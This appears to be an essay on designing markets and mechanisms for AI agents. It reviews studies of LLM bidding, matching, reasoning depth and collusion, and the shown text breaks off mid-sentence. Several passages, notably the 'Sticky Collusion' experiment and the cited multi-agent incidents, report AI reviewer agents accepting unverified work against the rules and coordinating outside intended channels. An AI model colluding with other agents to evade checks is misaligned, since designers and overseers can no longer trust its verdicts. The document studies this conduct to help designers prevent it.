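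| Game | Level stated: Sonnet 4.6 | Level stated: other three models | Past choices only: all four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number game | 49% | 89–91% | 81–91% |
| All-pay auction | 54% | 88–93% | 10–18% |
| Demand game | 49% | 84–88% | 0.5–2.5% |
| Ring | 41% | 71–87% | 55–66% |

Sonnet 4.6 was within one level of the right answer in at least 91% of trials in every game where it knew its opponent's level. Beyond level 4, it tended to stop one step short. Zhang and Sarkar checked its written reasoning and found that the individual steps were right but the chains of steps were the wrong length.

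The models found it much harder to work out an opponent's level from past choices in some games than in others. Their estimates were usually within one level in the all-pay auction, but nearly always off by more than one in the demand game. The models recognised level-0 opponents but still reasoned several steps further than they needed to. When the right answer in the number game was 50, the lowest number available, they named 70 in 64 of 80 trials.

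In the 12-part version of Sefton and Yavaş's red and blue game, the first player to choose red is fined 90 points, so an agent that switches from blue to red one part too early can incur the fine. Suppose a level-0 agent chooses red in every part. A level-1 agent then chooses blue in part 1, which leaves the fine to its opponent, and red from part 2 on. A level-2 agent expects this and chooses blue in parts 1 and 2. In general, a level-k agent chooses blue in the first k parts and red afterwards, so the designer needs level-12 agents to get blue in every part. By this measure, most of the students were at level 3 or 4.

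Against a level-4 opponent, the best plan is to choose blue five times. The fifth blue loses the agent 480/12 = 40 points but avoids the fine of 90. An agent that stops one step short, as Sonnet 4.6 often did, ends up 50 points worse off.

Zhang and Sarkar stopped at level 10, so we can't tell from their results whether models would manage 50 steps, or the 20,000 in Nishimura's construction. A capable model might not need to count, because it could notice that the same argument applies to every part, as in a proof by induction, and choose blue throughout. But this is the best plan only if its opponent does the same. Against a level-4 opponent, the seven unnecessary blues would lose the model 7 × 40 = 280 points.

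### Joining when the payoff depends on others

*Recursive Reasoning or Statistical Extrapolation?* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a game much like the checking service. Each of 50 agents has a private value between 0 and 49 and sees a public price p. An agent that joins gets its own value, plus β for every agent that joins (including itself), minus p. An agent that stays out gets 0.

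If the others join whenever their values are above some cut-off c, an agent that joins can expect 50 − c members in total. It should therefore join if its own value is above p − β(50 − c). In equilibrium everyone uses the same cut-off, which gives

c = (p − 50β)/(1 − β)

With β = 0.75 and a price of 42.5, the cut-off is 20, so about 30 agents join. Agents can reach this equilibrium by reasoning about each other in steps, because each step multiplies the remaining uncertainty about the cut-off by β. Starting from a range of 49, they need 3 steps to get within 1 of the cut-off if β is 0.25, and 14 if β is 0.75.

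Without history to learn from, groups of GPT-5 agents typically missed the predicted number of members by 6.7 at the lower β and by 14.0 at the higher one. They responded too little to the price, so too many joined when it was high and too few when it was low. At β = 0.75, a rise of 1 in the price should raise the cut-off by 4, of which 1 comes from the agent's own extra cost and 3 from expecting other agents to leave. Agents that underrate this indirect effect would make the error that Liu and colleagues observed.

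Showing the agents three earlier rounds helped when prices followed a trend. With rising prices and β at 0.75, the typical error fell from 11.1 to 5.6. With prices that jumped between high and low in a "converging" pattern, it fell only from 18.7 to 14.2. The equilibrium doesn't depend on past prices, so Liu and colleagues conclude that the agents were extending trends instead of reasoning about each other. One result fits this conclusion less neatly, because seeing earlier rounds also cut the error from 17.2 to 3.3 in a "diverging" pattern with β at 0.25.

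GPT-5 is more than a year old, and newer models may do better. Either way, the designer of a checking service can avoid the problem with the conditional promises described earlier, which make joining best for each agent whatever it believes about the others.

### Remembered answers

Models are trained on decades of research on famous games, so a correct answer may come from memory. Zhang and Sarkar cite two tests of this from 2026. Georgousis and colleagues changed the payoffs of well-known games and found that models kept playing the textbook strategy even when the equilibrium had moved. Nie and colleagues replaced named games with randomly generated payoff tables, and performance dropped sharply.

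There is also some evidence that models reason to a fixed depth. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) studied Qwen 2.5, an older family of open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. In one test, players guessed a number from 0 to 100, and the guess closest to two-thirds of the average won. Repeatedly deleting dominated guesses leaves only 0. The largest model answered 44.4 at every randomness setting, which is the highest guess left after two rounds of deletion (two-thirds of 100 is 66.7, and two-thirds of that is 44.4).

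Teo's other test was a ten-round game for groups of four. Each player gets 20 tokens a round, and every token put into a common pot returns 0.4 tokens to each member of the group. A contributor therefore loses 0.6 tokens for each one put in, so the dominant strategy in a single round is to keep everything. People start by contributing about half their tokens and then cut back by about 0.9 tokens a round. At every model size, the models' average contributions stayed level or rose slightly. Even when the prompt marked the last round, the largest model kept contributing at four of the five randomness settings.

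Teo concludes that these models pick a level of reasoning from the type of game and don't update it during play. This probably doesn't describe the best current models, since Teo also cites a benchmark by Affonso in which more capable models did stop cooperating in the last round. The older models are still relevant to an open market, where owners may choose a small model to save money.

### Truthful bids

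An agent with a dominant strategy doesn't have to work out how many steps of reasoning other agents will take, but the mechanism may still have bad equilibria. Suppose two bidders in a second-price auction value an item at 40 and 10. If the low-value bidder bids 50 and the other bids 0, neither gains by changing its bid alone, and the item goes to the bidder who values it less. A designer can ignore this equilibrium if she is confident that agents will play their dominant strategy of bidding their true values.

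Whether AI agents play the optimal strategy depends on the model. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) ran two models 30 times each in an auction where truthful bidding is a dominant strategy. One model bid its exact value in all 30 runs, and the other did so in one. The second model's bids were still close enough to its values that the right bidder won every time, so its errors could affect the price but not who won.

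*Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026) tested whether a different auction format makes truthful bidding easier. Three bidders with values from $0 to $49 bid in either a sealed-bid second-price auction or an ascending auction. In the ascending auction, the price rises in 50-cent steps, each bidder says at every step whether it will stay, and the last bidder left pays the price at which the runner-up dropped out. The four models in the main test are all old or small by current standards.

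| Model | Average bid minus value, sealed | Average bid minus value, ascending |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −$0.50 | −$0.10 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −$1.60 | −$1.20 |
| GPT-4o | −$3.30 | −$0.50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −$5.30 | −$0.30 |

The sealed and ascending auctions have the same dominant strategy, but only the ascending auction is obviously strategy-proof. Suppose a bidder values the item at $30. In the sealed auction, the worst result of bidding $30 is to lose and get nothing, while the best result of bidding $25 is to win against rivals that bid nothing, for a gain of $30. To see that $25 is never better, the bidder has to compare the two bids for each possible set of rival bids. In the ascending auction, a bidder that leaves at $25 gets nothing, so staying until $30 can't be worse. The bidder also can't gain by staying past $30.

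The older models often bid in ways that did not fit the auction they were in. With three bidders and values spread evenly, each bidder should in theory bid two-thirds of its value if the winner pays its own bid, its full value if the winner pays the second-highest bid, and twice its value if the winner pays the third-highest. GPT-4o bid between 82% and 88% of its value in all three. Before bidding, it wrote a short plan, which was usually to bid a little below its value to protect its profit, whichever rule applied.

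A better explanation of the rules helped these models. When Zhu and colleagues laid out what happens after winning and after losing, and pointed out that a bid decides whether the bidder wins but not what it pays, the average size of the error in sealed bids fell from $3.20 to $1.29. A general instruction to consider what the other bidders would do raised the error from $3.16 to $3.93. Better bids did not come with better statements of why truthful bidding is safe, so the models' plans were a poor guide to these changes.

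In an appendix, Zhu and colleagues report results for four stronger models: Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini. Under the standard instructions, their sealed bids were off by an average of 3 cents. Rewording the instructions without changing the rule made two of the models much less accurate. The new text described a "price to win", equal to the highest bid by any other player, and said that a player who bids more than this wins and pays it. Sonnet 5's average error rose from zero to $8.70 and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from $0.12 to $2.24, while GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini were unaffected.

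Sonnet 5's errors came from 145 plans that treated the auction as a first-price auction. Most were written under the new wording, and they correctly derived the first-price equilibrium, in which each bidder offers two-thirds of its value. If all three bidders make this mistake, the bidder with the highest value still wins, but the average price falls from about $24.50 to $16.30. If only one makes it, a bidder with a value of $45 would bid $30 and lose to a truthful rival with a value of $35.

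Human bidding is an imperfect guide to these mistakes. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) compares five models with results from published laboratory experiments. People tend to bid above their value in second-price auctions, but GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3 8B tended to bid below it. A designer who set a reserve price or a fee to correct for human overbidding could therefore make outcomes worse with these models.

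But the older large models struggled with roughly the same auction formats as people do. Both did worse in first-price than second-price auctions, and ascending prices reduced the errors of both. GPT-5-mini, which the 2026 version of the paper includes, bid almost exactly as theory predicts when each bidder had its own value for the item. It was less reliable when the item was worth the same to everyone but bidders could only estimate its value. The highest bidder has then probably overestimated, so bidders that don't allow for this pay too much. Economists call this the *winner's curse*, and it was worse in first-price than second-price auctions for all five models, including GPT-5-mini. An agent bidding for a used server, whose condition matters to every bidder, faces the same problem.

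### Honest rankings

Truthfulness also matters in mechanisms without money, such as those that assign students to schools. In *deferred acceptance*, each student applies to their favourite school, each school provisionally keeps the applicants it ranks highest, and rejected students apply to their next choice until there are no new rejections. A student never does worse by ranking schools honestly, because a rejection by one school doesn't hurt their chances at the next.

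Zhu and colleagues ran this procedure with four students and four schools, using the same four older models as in their main auction test. On average, the models put 4.2% of school pairs in the wrong order. Telling them that a rejection only redirects an application cut this share to 0.2%, while asking them to plan for a rejection by their first choice raised it to 7.8%.

They also tried an obviously strategy-proof version that replaces the full ranking with simple questions, such as whether a given school is the student's favourite among those still available. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash made no mistakes in this version, Gemma 3 27B made mistakes in 1.4% of its decisions, and Claude 3.5 Haiku in 8.2%. These rates are per decision, so they don't show whether the models did better with the questions than with full rankings.

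Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) ran a larger test in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, using Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.2 with its reasoning mode switched off. Five applicants ranked five places, and everyone knew everyone else's preferences, which makes profitable lies easier to find. Besides deferred acceptance, the mechanisms included *random serial dictatorship*, in which applicants, in random order, each get their favourite remaining place, and a modified deferred acceptance that makes applicants better off but sometimes rewards lying.

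| Mechanism | Is honesty dominant? | Honest AI agents | Honest people in earlier experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random serial dictatorship | yes | 99–100% | 40–60% |
| Deferred acceptance | yes | 95% | about 55% |
| Modified deferred acceptance | no | 87% | about 70% |

The comparisons for the two kinds of deferred acceptance are more reliable than the others, because Hoshino and colleagues used the instructions and some of the preferences from a human experiment. If five agents are each honest 95% of the time and their mistakes are independent, all five are honest in 77% of runs. If each is honest 87% of the time, this falls to 50%. But a match can still be stable when some agents make mistakes, meaning that no applicant and place would both prefer each other to what they got. Under deferred acceptance, at least 86% of runs in every setting ended in a stable match.

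The models were not always honest when honesty was a dominant strategy. *Top trading cycles* is a more complicated mechanism in which applicants in effect swap their priorities at different schools. Honesty is dominant there too, but Gemini 2.5 Flash was honest in only about 70 to 90% of cases, less often than in the modified deferred acceptance, where lying can benefit an applicant. GPT-5.2 was less honest when the places were jobs than when they were schools, in otherwise identical problems.

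The models also took advantage of a mechanism that rewards lying. In the *Boston mechanism*, schools fill their places permanently in each round, so a student rejected by a popular first choice may find the second choice already full. The agents often misreported their preferences and usually did at least as well as they would have if everyone had been honest. In the modified deferred acceptance, their lies often backfired. So a designer can't count on AI agents to be honest when lying benefits them, or to lie competently when the rules are complicated.

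### When agents know each other's values

Many full-implementation theorems, including Maskin's, assume that participants know one another's preferences. A platform could try to satisfy this assumption by telling every agent what the others want. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can backfire.

Their *double auction* has three buyers and three sellers, each trading a single unit. All six name a price at the same time. The mechanism pairs the highest bid with the lowest asking price, the next highest with the next lowest, and so on. A pair trades at the midpoint of its two prices if the bid is at least as high as the asking price, and trading stops at the first pair that fails this test. In one version, agents knew only their own value or cost and the order of the others' values and costs. In another, they knew the others' exact values and costs.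 The table shows what share of the possible gains from trade the agents achieved.

| Model | Order only | Exact values |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |

The mechanism nearly always paired the right agents. For GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, more than 99% of the gains were available from the pairs it formed. The trades failed because agents that knew the exact values pushed for better prices. Suppose a buyer values an item at 80 and the seller's cost is 20. If the buyer bids 30 and the seller asks 70, each hoping for a better deal, they lose a trade worth 60. Across all ten models that Erdogan and colleagues tested, sellers set higher markups over their costs when they knew the exact values. Exact values also lowered the gains when different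 models traded with each other, by 5 to 15 percentage points in all six pairings of four models.

These results don't contradict Maskin's theorem, because this double auction is not a full-implementation mechanism. In the example, it is an equilibrium for both agents to name the same price, anywhere between 20 and 80. A bid of 20 against an asking price of 80 is also an equilibrium, because neither agent can profit by changing only its own price, even though no trade takes place. But the results show that shared knowledge of preferences, which the theorems assume, can lead to worse outcomes when the rules leave agents with something to dispute. A designer who publishes the agents' values before ruling out the bad equilibria may end up with a worse market than if she had kept the values private.

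In other settings, knowing the exact values did less harm or helped. When two agents bargained over ten kinds of goods instead of two, exact values improved the results for nine of the ten models, because good trades were harder to find without them. GPT-5.1 went from 63.8% to 80.4% of the possible gains.

The agents also came close to theory in the simplest kind of bargaining, where one side makes an offer and the other accepts or rejects it. In the subgame-perfect equilibrium, the side making the offer takes almost all the gains, because the other side does better accepting a small gain than getting nothing. GPT-5.1 sellers that moved first took 97.3% of the gains in the deals they reached when they knew the exact values, and 68.8% when they knew only whether a profitable deal existed. These results are encouraging for mechanisms such as Price & Choose, which rely on the second participant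 to respond to a very small advantage.

A platform may be able to use the agents' exact values without showing them to the agents. Erdogan and colleagues gave these values to a mediator that proposed trades to maximise the total gain, and the results were close to the best possible. In a real market, though, the mediator would have to ask the agents for their values, and they might lie.

### Mechanisms too complicated for people

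Economists often choose simple mechanisms because people misplay complicated ones. If AI agents make fewer mistakes, designers could use mechanisms that work in theory but have been impractical for people. Hoshino and colleagues make a version of this argument, expecting misunderstandings of the rules to be much less of a problem in markets of AI agents. The models they tested sometimes named a mechanism and its dominant strategy when the prompt mentioned neither.

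The argument is convincing for well-known mechanisms with a dominant strategy. A designer may no longer need to run an ascending auction to get truthful bids. In Zhu and colleagues' ascending auction, a bidder who values the item at $49 may have to answer almost a hundred questions, whereas GPT-5 plays the sealed-bid version correctly with a single bid. Hoshino and colleagues suggest that designers publish explanations of their mechanisms so that future models learn how to play them.

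This is less convincing for new or modified mechanisms, where a remembered answer may be wrong. Claude Sonnet 5 was able to analyse an auction, but it bid two-thirds of its value because it analysed the wrong one. If a designer alters a famous mechanism to rule out its bad equilibria, models may likewise recognise the original and play its strategy. Publishing an explanation may also help little with mechanisms that depend on many steps of reasoning, because each agent must believe that the others have understood the explanation and will act on it.

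None of these experiments tested a classic full-implementation mechanism, such as Maskin's or Abreu and Matsushima's. The participation game comes closest because it has a unique equilibrium that agents can find by reasoning in steps, but GPT-5 played far from it when each agent's payoff depended heavily on the others' actions.

A designer could get more direct evidence by running Sefton and Yavaş's game with the models she expects in her market. The number of blue choices before the first red would measure how far each model follows the deletion argument. She should change the colours, payoffs and wording between runs, because a model trained on descriptions of the experiment may choose blue from memory. She should also pair different models, since an agent that always chooses blue against a copy of itself may switch to red if it expects a weaker opponent to switch.

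## Can agents defeat the mechanism by making agreements among themselves?

The newer models in Zhu and colleagues' tests bid almost exactly their true values in a second-price auction, where no agent can do better with a different bid. But two agents might do better by changing their bids together. Nash equilibrium and dominance only rule out gains an agent could make by acting differently on its own, so guarantees based on them don't cover groups acting together.

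The effect of agreements among agents depends on whether the agents can enforce them. If they can't, a guarantee based on iterated strict dominance still holds in theory. Software agents may be able to make agreements binding by paying each other automatically or by reading each other's code.

### A bidding ring

Suppose three agents bid for a used server in a second-price auction. Agent X values it at 10, Y at 8 and Z at 5. If they all bid truthfully, X wins and pays 8. Now suppose X and Y agree that Y will stay out. X still wins but pays only 5, and it gives Y half of the 3 it saves.

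| | X gains | Y gains | Z gains | Seller receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All bid truthfully | 2 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Y stays out and X pays it 1.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 5 |

The server still goes to the agent that values it most, so the ring does no harm if that is the designer's only goal. The ring does take 3 out of 8 from her revenue, which matters if she also wants revenue.

Neither member has a reason to cheat the other during the auction. X still bids 10, so Y could win only by paying 10 for something it values at 8. A first-price auction is harder to rig. X would try to win with a bid just above 5, and Y could then outbid it by a cent and gain almost 3, twice its share of the deal. To prevent that, X would have to pay Y the whole 3, which would leave X no better off than without the ring.

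### Which groups a guarantee covers

The strictest standard is *strong equilibrium*, in which no group of agents can change its strategies so that every member gains. The usual definition ignores payments between agents. In the example above, truthful bidding meets this standard if each agent has to choose a fixed bid, because only one agent can win and Y gains nothing by staying out unless X pays it. It fails if agents can randomise. Suppose Y bids 6, while X bids 10 with probability 0.6 and zero otherwise. X then gains 0.6 × (10 − 6) = 2.4 on average instead of 2. Y wins at a price of 5 the rest of the time, so it gains 0.4 × (8 − 5) = 1.2 on average instead of nothing. *Strong Nash equilibria and mixed strategies* (Braggion, Gatti and colleagues, 2015) also uses a stricter version that excludes changes that help one member and hurt none. Truthful bidding fails that version even with fixed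 bids, because Y can stay out without losing anything, which raises X's gain by 3. If agents can pay each other, any change that raises a group's total payoff can benefit all its members.

Letting groups act together sometimes helps the designer. In the original checking service, without bonuses, nobody joining was an equilibrium because an agent that joined alone would lose 4. But if three agents could agree to join together, each would gain 2. Nobody joining is therefore not a strong equilibrium, and the designer doesn't have to pay to remove it.

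But the designer can achieve fewer targets. In *Implementation and Strong Nash Equilibrium*, Maskin asked which target rules a designer can implement when any group may deviate. The no-veto-power condition helped guarantee implementation in his theorem for Nash equilibrium, but it no longer does so here. Suppose three agents must choose a common data format, and the target rule selects any format that at least two of them rank first.

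| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | P | Q | R |
| Agent 2 | Q | R | P |
| Agent 3 | R | P | Q |

The rule works only if any two agents that share a favourite can get it by acting together. But in this table, whatever the outcome, some pair of agents wants to switch to another. Agents 2 and 3 prefer R to P, agents 1 and 2 prefer Q to R, and agents 1 and 3 prefer P to Q. No outcome is a strong equilibrium, so no mechanism can implement the rule in strong equilibrium.

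Braggion and colleagues note that critics find strong equilibrium too demanding, because it allows unlimited private communication and often doesn't exist. They also prove that a strong equilibrium almost never involves randomising. In a two-player game, it can do so only if, among the outcomes the players randomise over, neither can gain unless the other loses or is indifferent. A protocol that relies on random inspections is therefore unlikely to have a strong equilibrium that includes them.

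The inspection game described earlier shows why. An agent that cheats gains 2 if the checker skips the inspection and loses 2 if the checker inspects, and the checker's payoff is the opposite. Suppose inspecting also lowers the checker's payoff by 0.4. In equilibrium the agent cheats 10% of the time and the checker inspects half the time, so the agent averages 0 and the checker averages −0.2. If they agree that the checker will never inspect and the agent will cheat only 5% of the time, the agent averages 0.1 and the checker −0.1, which is 0.1 better for each.

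The agent is unlikely to keep this agreement, because once the checker stops inspecting, the agent does best by cheating every time. A weaker standard, *coalition-proof equilibrium*, therefore considers only self-enforcing agreements, meaning those that no member or subgroup would go on to break in a self-enforcing way. The equilibrium with random inspections meets this standard, although it isn't a strong equilibrium.

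Any equilibrium that iterated strict dominance singles out also resists such agreements. If some agents agree on a different plan while the others stick to the equilibrium, the same deletions still apply within the group, so at least one member would gain by breaking the agreement. The bonuses for the checking service and the small fines of an Abreu–Matsushima mechanism both provide this protection. Truthful bidding in a second-price auction doesn't, because it is only weakly dominant. Y loses nothing by staying out, so even a tiny payment can persuade it to do so.

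The protection assumes that agents will break an agreement whenever they gain by doing so. In Sefton and Yavaş's experiment, most students ended up choosing red, which paid both players more than the designer's outcome, although neither could make the other choose it.

### Limits on size and information

Large groups are harder to organise than small ones, so a designer may settle for protection against groups of up to k agents. In *Strong Equilibria in Bayesian Games with Bounded Group Size*, Han, Tao and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to agents with private information. They study *peer prediction*, a way to pay for reports that nobody can check. Each agent's pay depends on how well its report predicts the others' reports, which gives agents a reason to agree on a report in advance.

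In one example, 100 agents each see a signal that is "high" two-thirds of the time. An agent that sees "high" expects any other agent to see "high" with probability 0.8, and one that sees "low" expects any other agent to see "low" with probability 0.6. An agent that reports "high" earns 0.92 if the report it is compared with is also "high" and loses 0.28 if that report is "low".

Honest agents earn about 0.63 on average, but if everyone always reported "high", each would earn 0.92. With these payments, a group that agrees to always report "high" gains on average if it has at least 28 members. A member that sees "low" may still expect to lose from the agreement unless the group has at least 45 members. Honest reporting is therefore fairly safe from collusion among a few agents, but less safe from a company that supplies a third of them.

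Private information also makes it harder to divide the gains from collusion. Laffont and Martimort (1997, 2000) model collusion as a contract among agents that can pay each other but don't know each other's preferences. The contract has to give the agents a reason to be honest with one another. If Y values the server at 5.5, Y's absence saves X only 0.5, but Y can claim a value of 8 and demand 1.5. X may refuse to deal with an agent whose claims it can't check, and a designer can exploit that mistrust.

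Che and Kim showed in 2006 that in many settings with risk-neutral agents, the designer can do as well with collusion as without it. She in effect sells the whole activity to the group for a fixed sum, so false reports only move money between its members. This works if each agent decides separately whether to take part, and the agents collude only over their reports. It doesn't prevent the deal between X and Y, because they agree that Y won't take part.

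AI agents may overcome such mistrust more easily than people can. An agent could show another its instructions or logs, though the other would need some assurance that they were genuine.

### Agents that pay each other

Kolumbus and colleagues study owners who let their agents pay other agents during repeated play. Each owner sets a payment rule in advance, such as "pay the other agent 0.01 whenever it bids zero". The agents are *no-regret learners*, meaning that their average payoff over time is nearly as good as if they had always played the best single action in hindsight. They treat the payments as part of the game and adapt to them.

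These payments can overturn even a strictly dominant strategy. In one prisoner's dilemma without payments, both agents learn to defect and get 1/3 each, an outcome the designer could predict with certainty. If the first owner's agent pays the second slightly more than 1/3 for cooperating, cooperation becomes the second agent's dominant strategy. The first agent still defects, so the predicted outcome no longer occurs. Both owners gain, because the first agent gets almost 1.67 after the payment and the second gets slightly more than 1/3.

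In the second-price auction, payments can remove the seller's revenue entirely. X's owner could use the following rule:

- If X bids 10, it pays 0.01 to each rival that bids zero.
- If X bids anything else, it pays each rival 31.

The second promise makes bidding 10 strictly dominant for X. Y and Z can't profit by outbidding X, so they do best by bidding zero and collecting their cent. X wins at a price of zero and gains 9.98, compared with 2 when everyone bids truthfully. The 31 is an off-path payment, which X never has to make. Designers use such payments to rule out bad equilibria, but here a bidder uses one against the seller. Kolumbus and colleagues prove that payment rules like these are an approximate equilibrium between the owners, meaning that no owner can gain more than a very small amount by changing its rule. The result holds for any number of bidders, provided that the highest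 value is unique.

First-price auctions are somewhat less vulnerable. Suppose only X and Y bid, with values of 10 and 8. Without payments, X wins at a price of about 8. Kolumbus and colleagues find that if X pays Y each time Y bids zero, X does best by paying half of Y's value, which is 4 here. The agents then randomise their bids between 0 and 4. By the paper's formulas, X gains 3.6 on average instead of 2, Y gains 4 instead of nothing, and the seller's revenue falls from 8 to about 1.8. Y also wins about 29% of the auctions, even though it values the server less.

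In their simulations, the bids of common learning algorithms closely matched these predictions over 100,000 auctions. The model assumes that each owner keeps its payment rule fixed long enough for the agents to learn, and that the owners know one another's values. Agents that reason about an offer might react faster than these algorithms, or bargain for more than a cent.

A designer who can see payments between agents can include them in her analysis or forbid them. But they can pay each other on another platform, and the payment may look like an ordinary purchase.

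### Agents that read each other's code

Suppose two agents review each other's work, and each can check it carefully or wave it through. The designer rewards an agent that catches a careless partner, which gives these payoffs:

| | B checks | B waves through |
|---|---|---|
| A checks | 1, 1 | 4, 0 |
| A waves through | 0, 4 | 3, 3 |

Checking is strictly better for each agent whatever the other does, so it is the only equilibrium, and it is coalition-proof. Both agents would prefer that they both approve everything without checking, but neither can trust the other to do it.

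*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) shows how agents can escape this trap if each owner submits a program that can read the other's. Both owners submit the instruction "if the other program is identical to this one, wave through; otherwise, check". The programs match, so both agents wave everything through and get 3. If one owner submits anything else, the other owner's program checks, and the owner who deviated gets at most 1. Neither owner gains by changing programs, so waving through is an equilibrium even when the game is played only once.

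Similar programs can support many other outcomes. For example, A could always wave B's work through while B waves A's through only half the time, giving A an average payoff of 1.5 and B 3.5. Tennenholtz proves that programs can sustain any outcome in which each player gets at least the payoff that the others could hold it down to, which is 1 in this game. The game therefore has infinitely many equilibria once agents can use such programs, even though the designer had ruled out all but one.

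*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) points out that programs that require an exact copy are brittle, since both owners must submit the same program. A more robust program simulates its opponent and copies the result. To stop two such programs from simulating each other forever, each cooperates without running a simulation with a small probability ε. But *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) notes that with three players, each simulation starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average, so the number of simulations can grow forever. Even with two players, this method supports fewer outcomes than Tennenholtz's.

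Other programs cooperate only if they find a proof, up to a certain length, that the opponent will cooperate with them. Critch and colleagues proved in 2022 that two copies of such a program cooperate if the allowed proof length is large enough, even though each needs a proof about the other before it can act.

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when programs have only part of this information. Eight programs play a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperation represents collusion. A program's transparency level is the share of its uncertainty about the opponent's identity that its information removes. Its caution level is how confident it must be, before cooperating, that the opponent is one it would cooperate with.

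At a caution level of 0.8 and a transparency level of 0.47, both programs defected in every equilibrium. At a transparency level of 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population in which successful programs spread reached it. Less cautious programs needed far less information. At a caution level of 0.5, collusion became possible at a transparency level of 0.14 when the information concerned the programs' behaviour, and at 0.07 when it concerned their code. Programs that required certainty colluded only under full transparency.

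A designer can also use this result to prevent agreements, by limiting what agents learn about each other. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if a program can always change its action without changing what its opponent learns, the only outcomes that can occur without randomisation are those of the original game. A platform could therefore pair reviewers at random and hide their identities. The platform may need to hide nearly everything, though, because the thresholds are low for trusting programs, and agents may recognise their own model's writing style.

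These programs are a few lines long, whereas nobody can yet prove from a large language model's weights how it will behave. But owners could have their agents act through short programs on a blockchain, which others can read and the owners can't easily change.

### Does collusion fall apart on its own?

Self-interest can also undermine collusion, because an agent willing to cheat the seller may be willing to cheat its partner too. In a first-price auction, for example, Y would cheat X if X offered it only half the gain.

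*Strengthening Nash Equilibria* (Geffner and Tennenholtz, 2023) shows how a designer can encourage such betrayals. In its example, three pirates share 300 coins equally, but if exactly two defect, those two take 150 each. The designer adds an option to betray. If one pirate betrays and another defects, the betrayer gets all 300. Two pirates who agree to defect now each have a reason to betray the other, so the agreement isn't self-enforcing.

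They prove that a designer can protect any equilibrium of a game with bounded payoffs in this way. When players' private information is independent, the intended equilibrium is also at least as good for every player as any other equilibrium. Players don't use the added options if everyone plays as intended. However, the options depend on large rewards and punishments, and other equilibria may remain.

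Binding agreements undo this protection. If the two pirates have a contract to split whatever they get, neither gains by betraying the other, because they have 300 between them either way. A seller who rewards bidders for reporting a ring has a similar problem. If the reward exceeds the fine on the other members, agents can form rings just to report them and share the difference.

Collusion between AI agents may also persist for reasons other than self-interest. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) tested pairs of agents that checked each other's code. The rules allowed an agent to accept its partner's work only after seeing the complete log. The logs were always too long for the 200-character channel between the agents, so the only permitted verdict was to reject. But each agent earned 10 points for correctly judging the work, which made accepting profitable most of the time.

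Cahyono saved 15 histories for each of three models at the point where both agents had accepted unverified work twice, then restarted each history with one thing changed. The table shows how often both agents went on to accept.

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops and agents are told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
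| Unexplained penalty of 10 points | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Same penalty with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops and both memories are wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Pairs that had never received the reward never both accepted, so the reward started the behaviour and the agents' memories kept it going. The unexplained penalty had no statistically significant effect, but it was weak. If the partner's work is correct 90% of the time, accepting under the penalty loses an average of 1 point and rejecting earns 1, a difference of only 2 points per verdict. A larger penalty might have worked better. Telling agents which rule they had broken made a large difference for GPT-6-Luna.

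Replacing one agent reliably ended collusion only when the reward had also stopped. The newcomer then always rejected unverified work, but the remaining agent still accepted it in 56 to 99% of its verdicts, depending on the model. When the reward continued, collusion often returned. It formed within five rounds in 13 of 15 Gemini runs with one experienced agent, compared with 4 of 15 with two new agents. It also returned in 69 of 90 runs where the newcomer was a different model.

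This is only a partial test of whether betrayal breaks up collusion, because the agents had little to gain from betraying each other. Each earned points for its own verdict whatever its partner decided, and the GPT-6-Luna pairs never made an explicit agreement. The results fit a shared habit better than a cartel. Still, they show that a designer can't assume agents will return to the intended equilibrium once collusion no longer benefits them. The designer also can't rely on controlling how agents communicate. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes real incidents in which agents coordinated through channels their designers hadn't intended.

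The most effective remedy that left the agents' memories intact was to fix the rule they couldn't follow, a character limit. When Cahyono removed the limit and planted faulty work, the colluding agents read the full logs and accepted the faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases. The designer didn't have to catch or punish anyone, but she had to know what had started the collusion. In a bidding ring, the cause is the 3 that X and Y can take from the seller, which the designer can't remove as easily as a character limit.

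## Does a guarantee for one round survive repeated play?

X and Y needed a payment to hold their bidding ring together. Agents that interact repeatedly may not need to pay or talk to each other, because each can reward or punish the others with its next move. Most of the guarantees described so far cover a single round, but an online shop's agent may set prices every hour for years.

Repetition can bring back outcomes that a mechanism rules out in one round. A designer can exclude them again by making the rules depend on past play. But if the agents are patient, this works only when there is no alternative they all prefer to the designer's target. It therefore fails for patient sellers who can overcharge consumers, because they all prefer overcharging to the target.

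### How the future supports a high price

Suppose three sellers offer the same product at the same cost, and buyers always choose the cheapest. In a single round, competition drives the price down to cost, because at any higher price a seller can win all the buyers by charging a cent less. Now suppose the sellers repeat this indefinitely. If all three charge the monopoly price, they earn 60 a round in total, or 20 each. A seller that undercuts the others earns almost 60 once, but if they respond by charging cost forever, it earns nothing after that.

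Let δ be the weight a seller gives to the next round relative to the current one. Keeping the price high is worth

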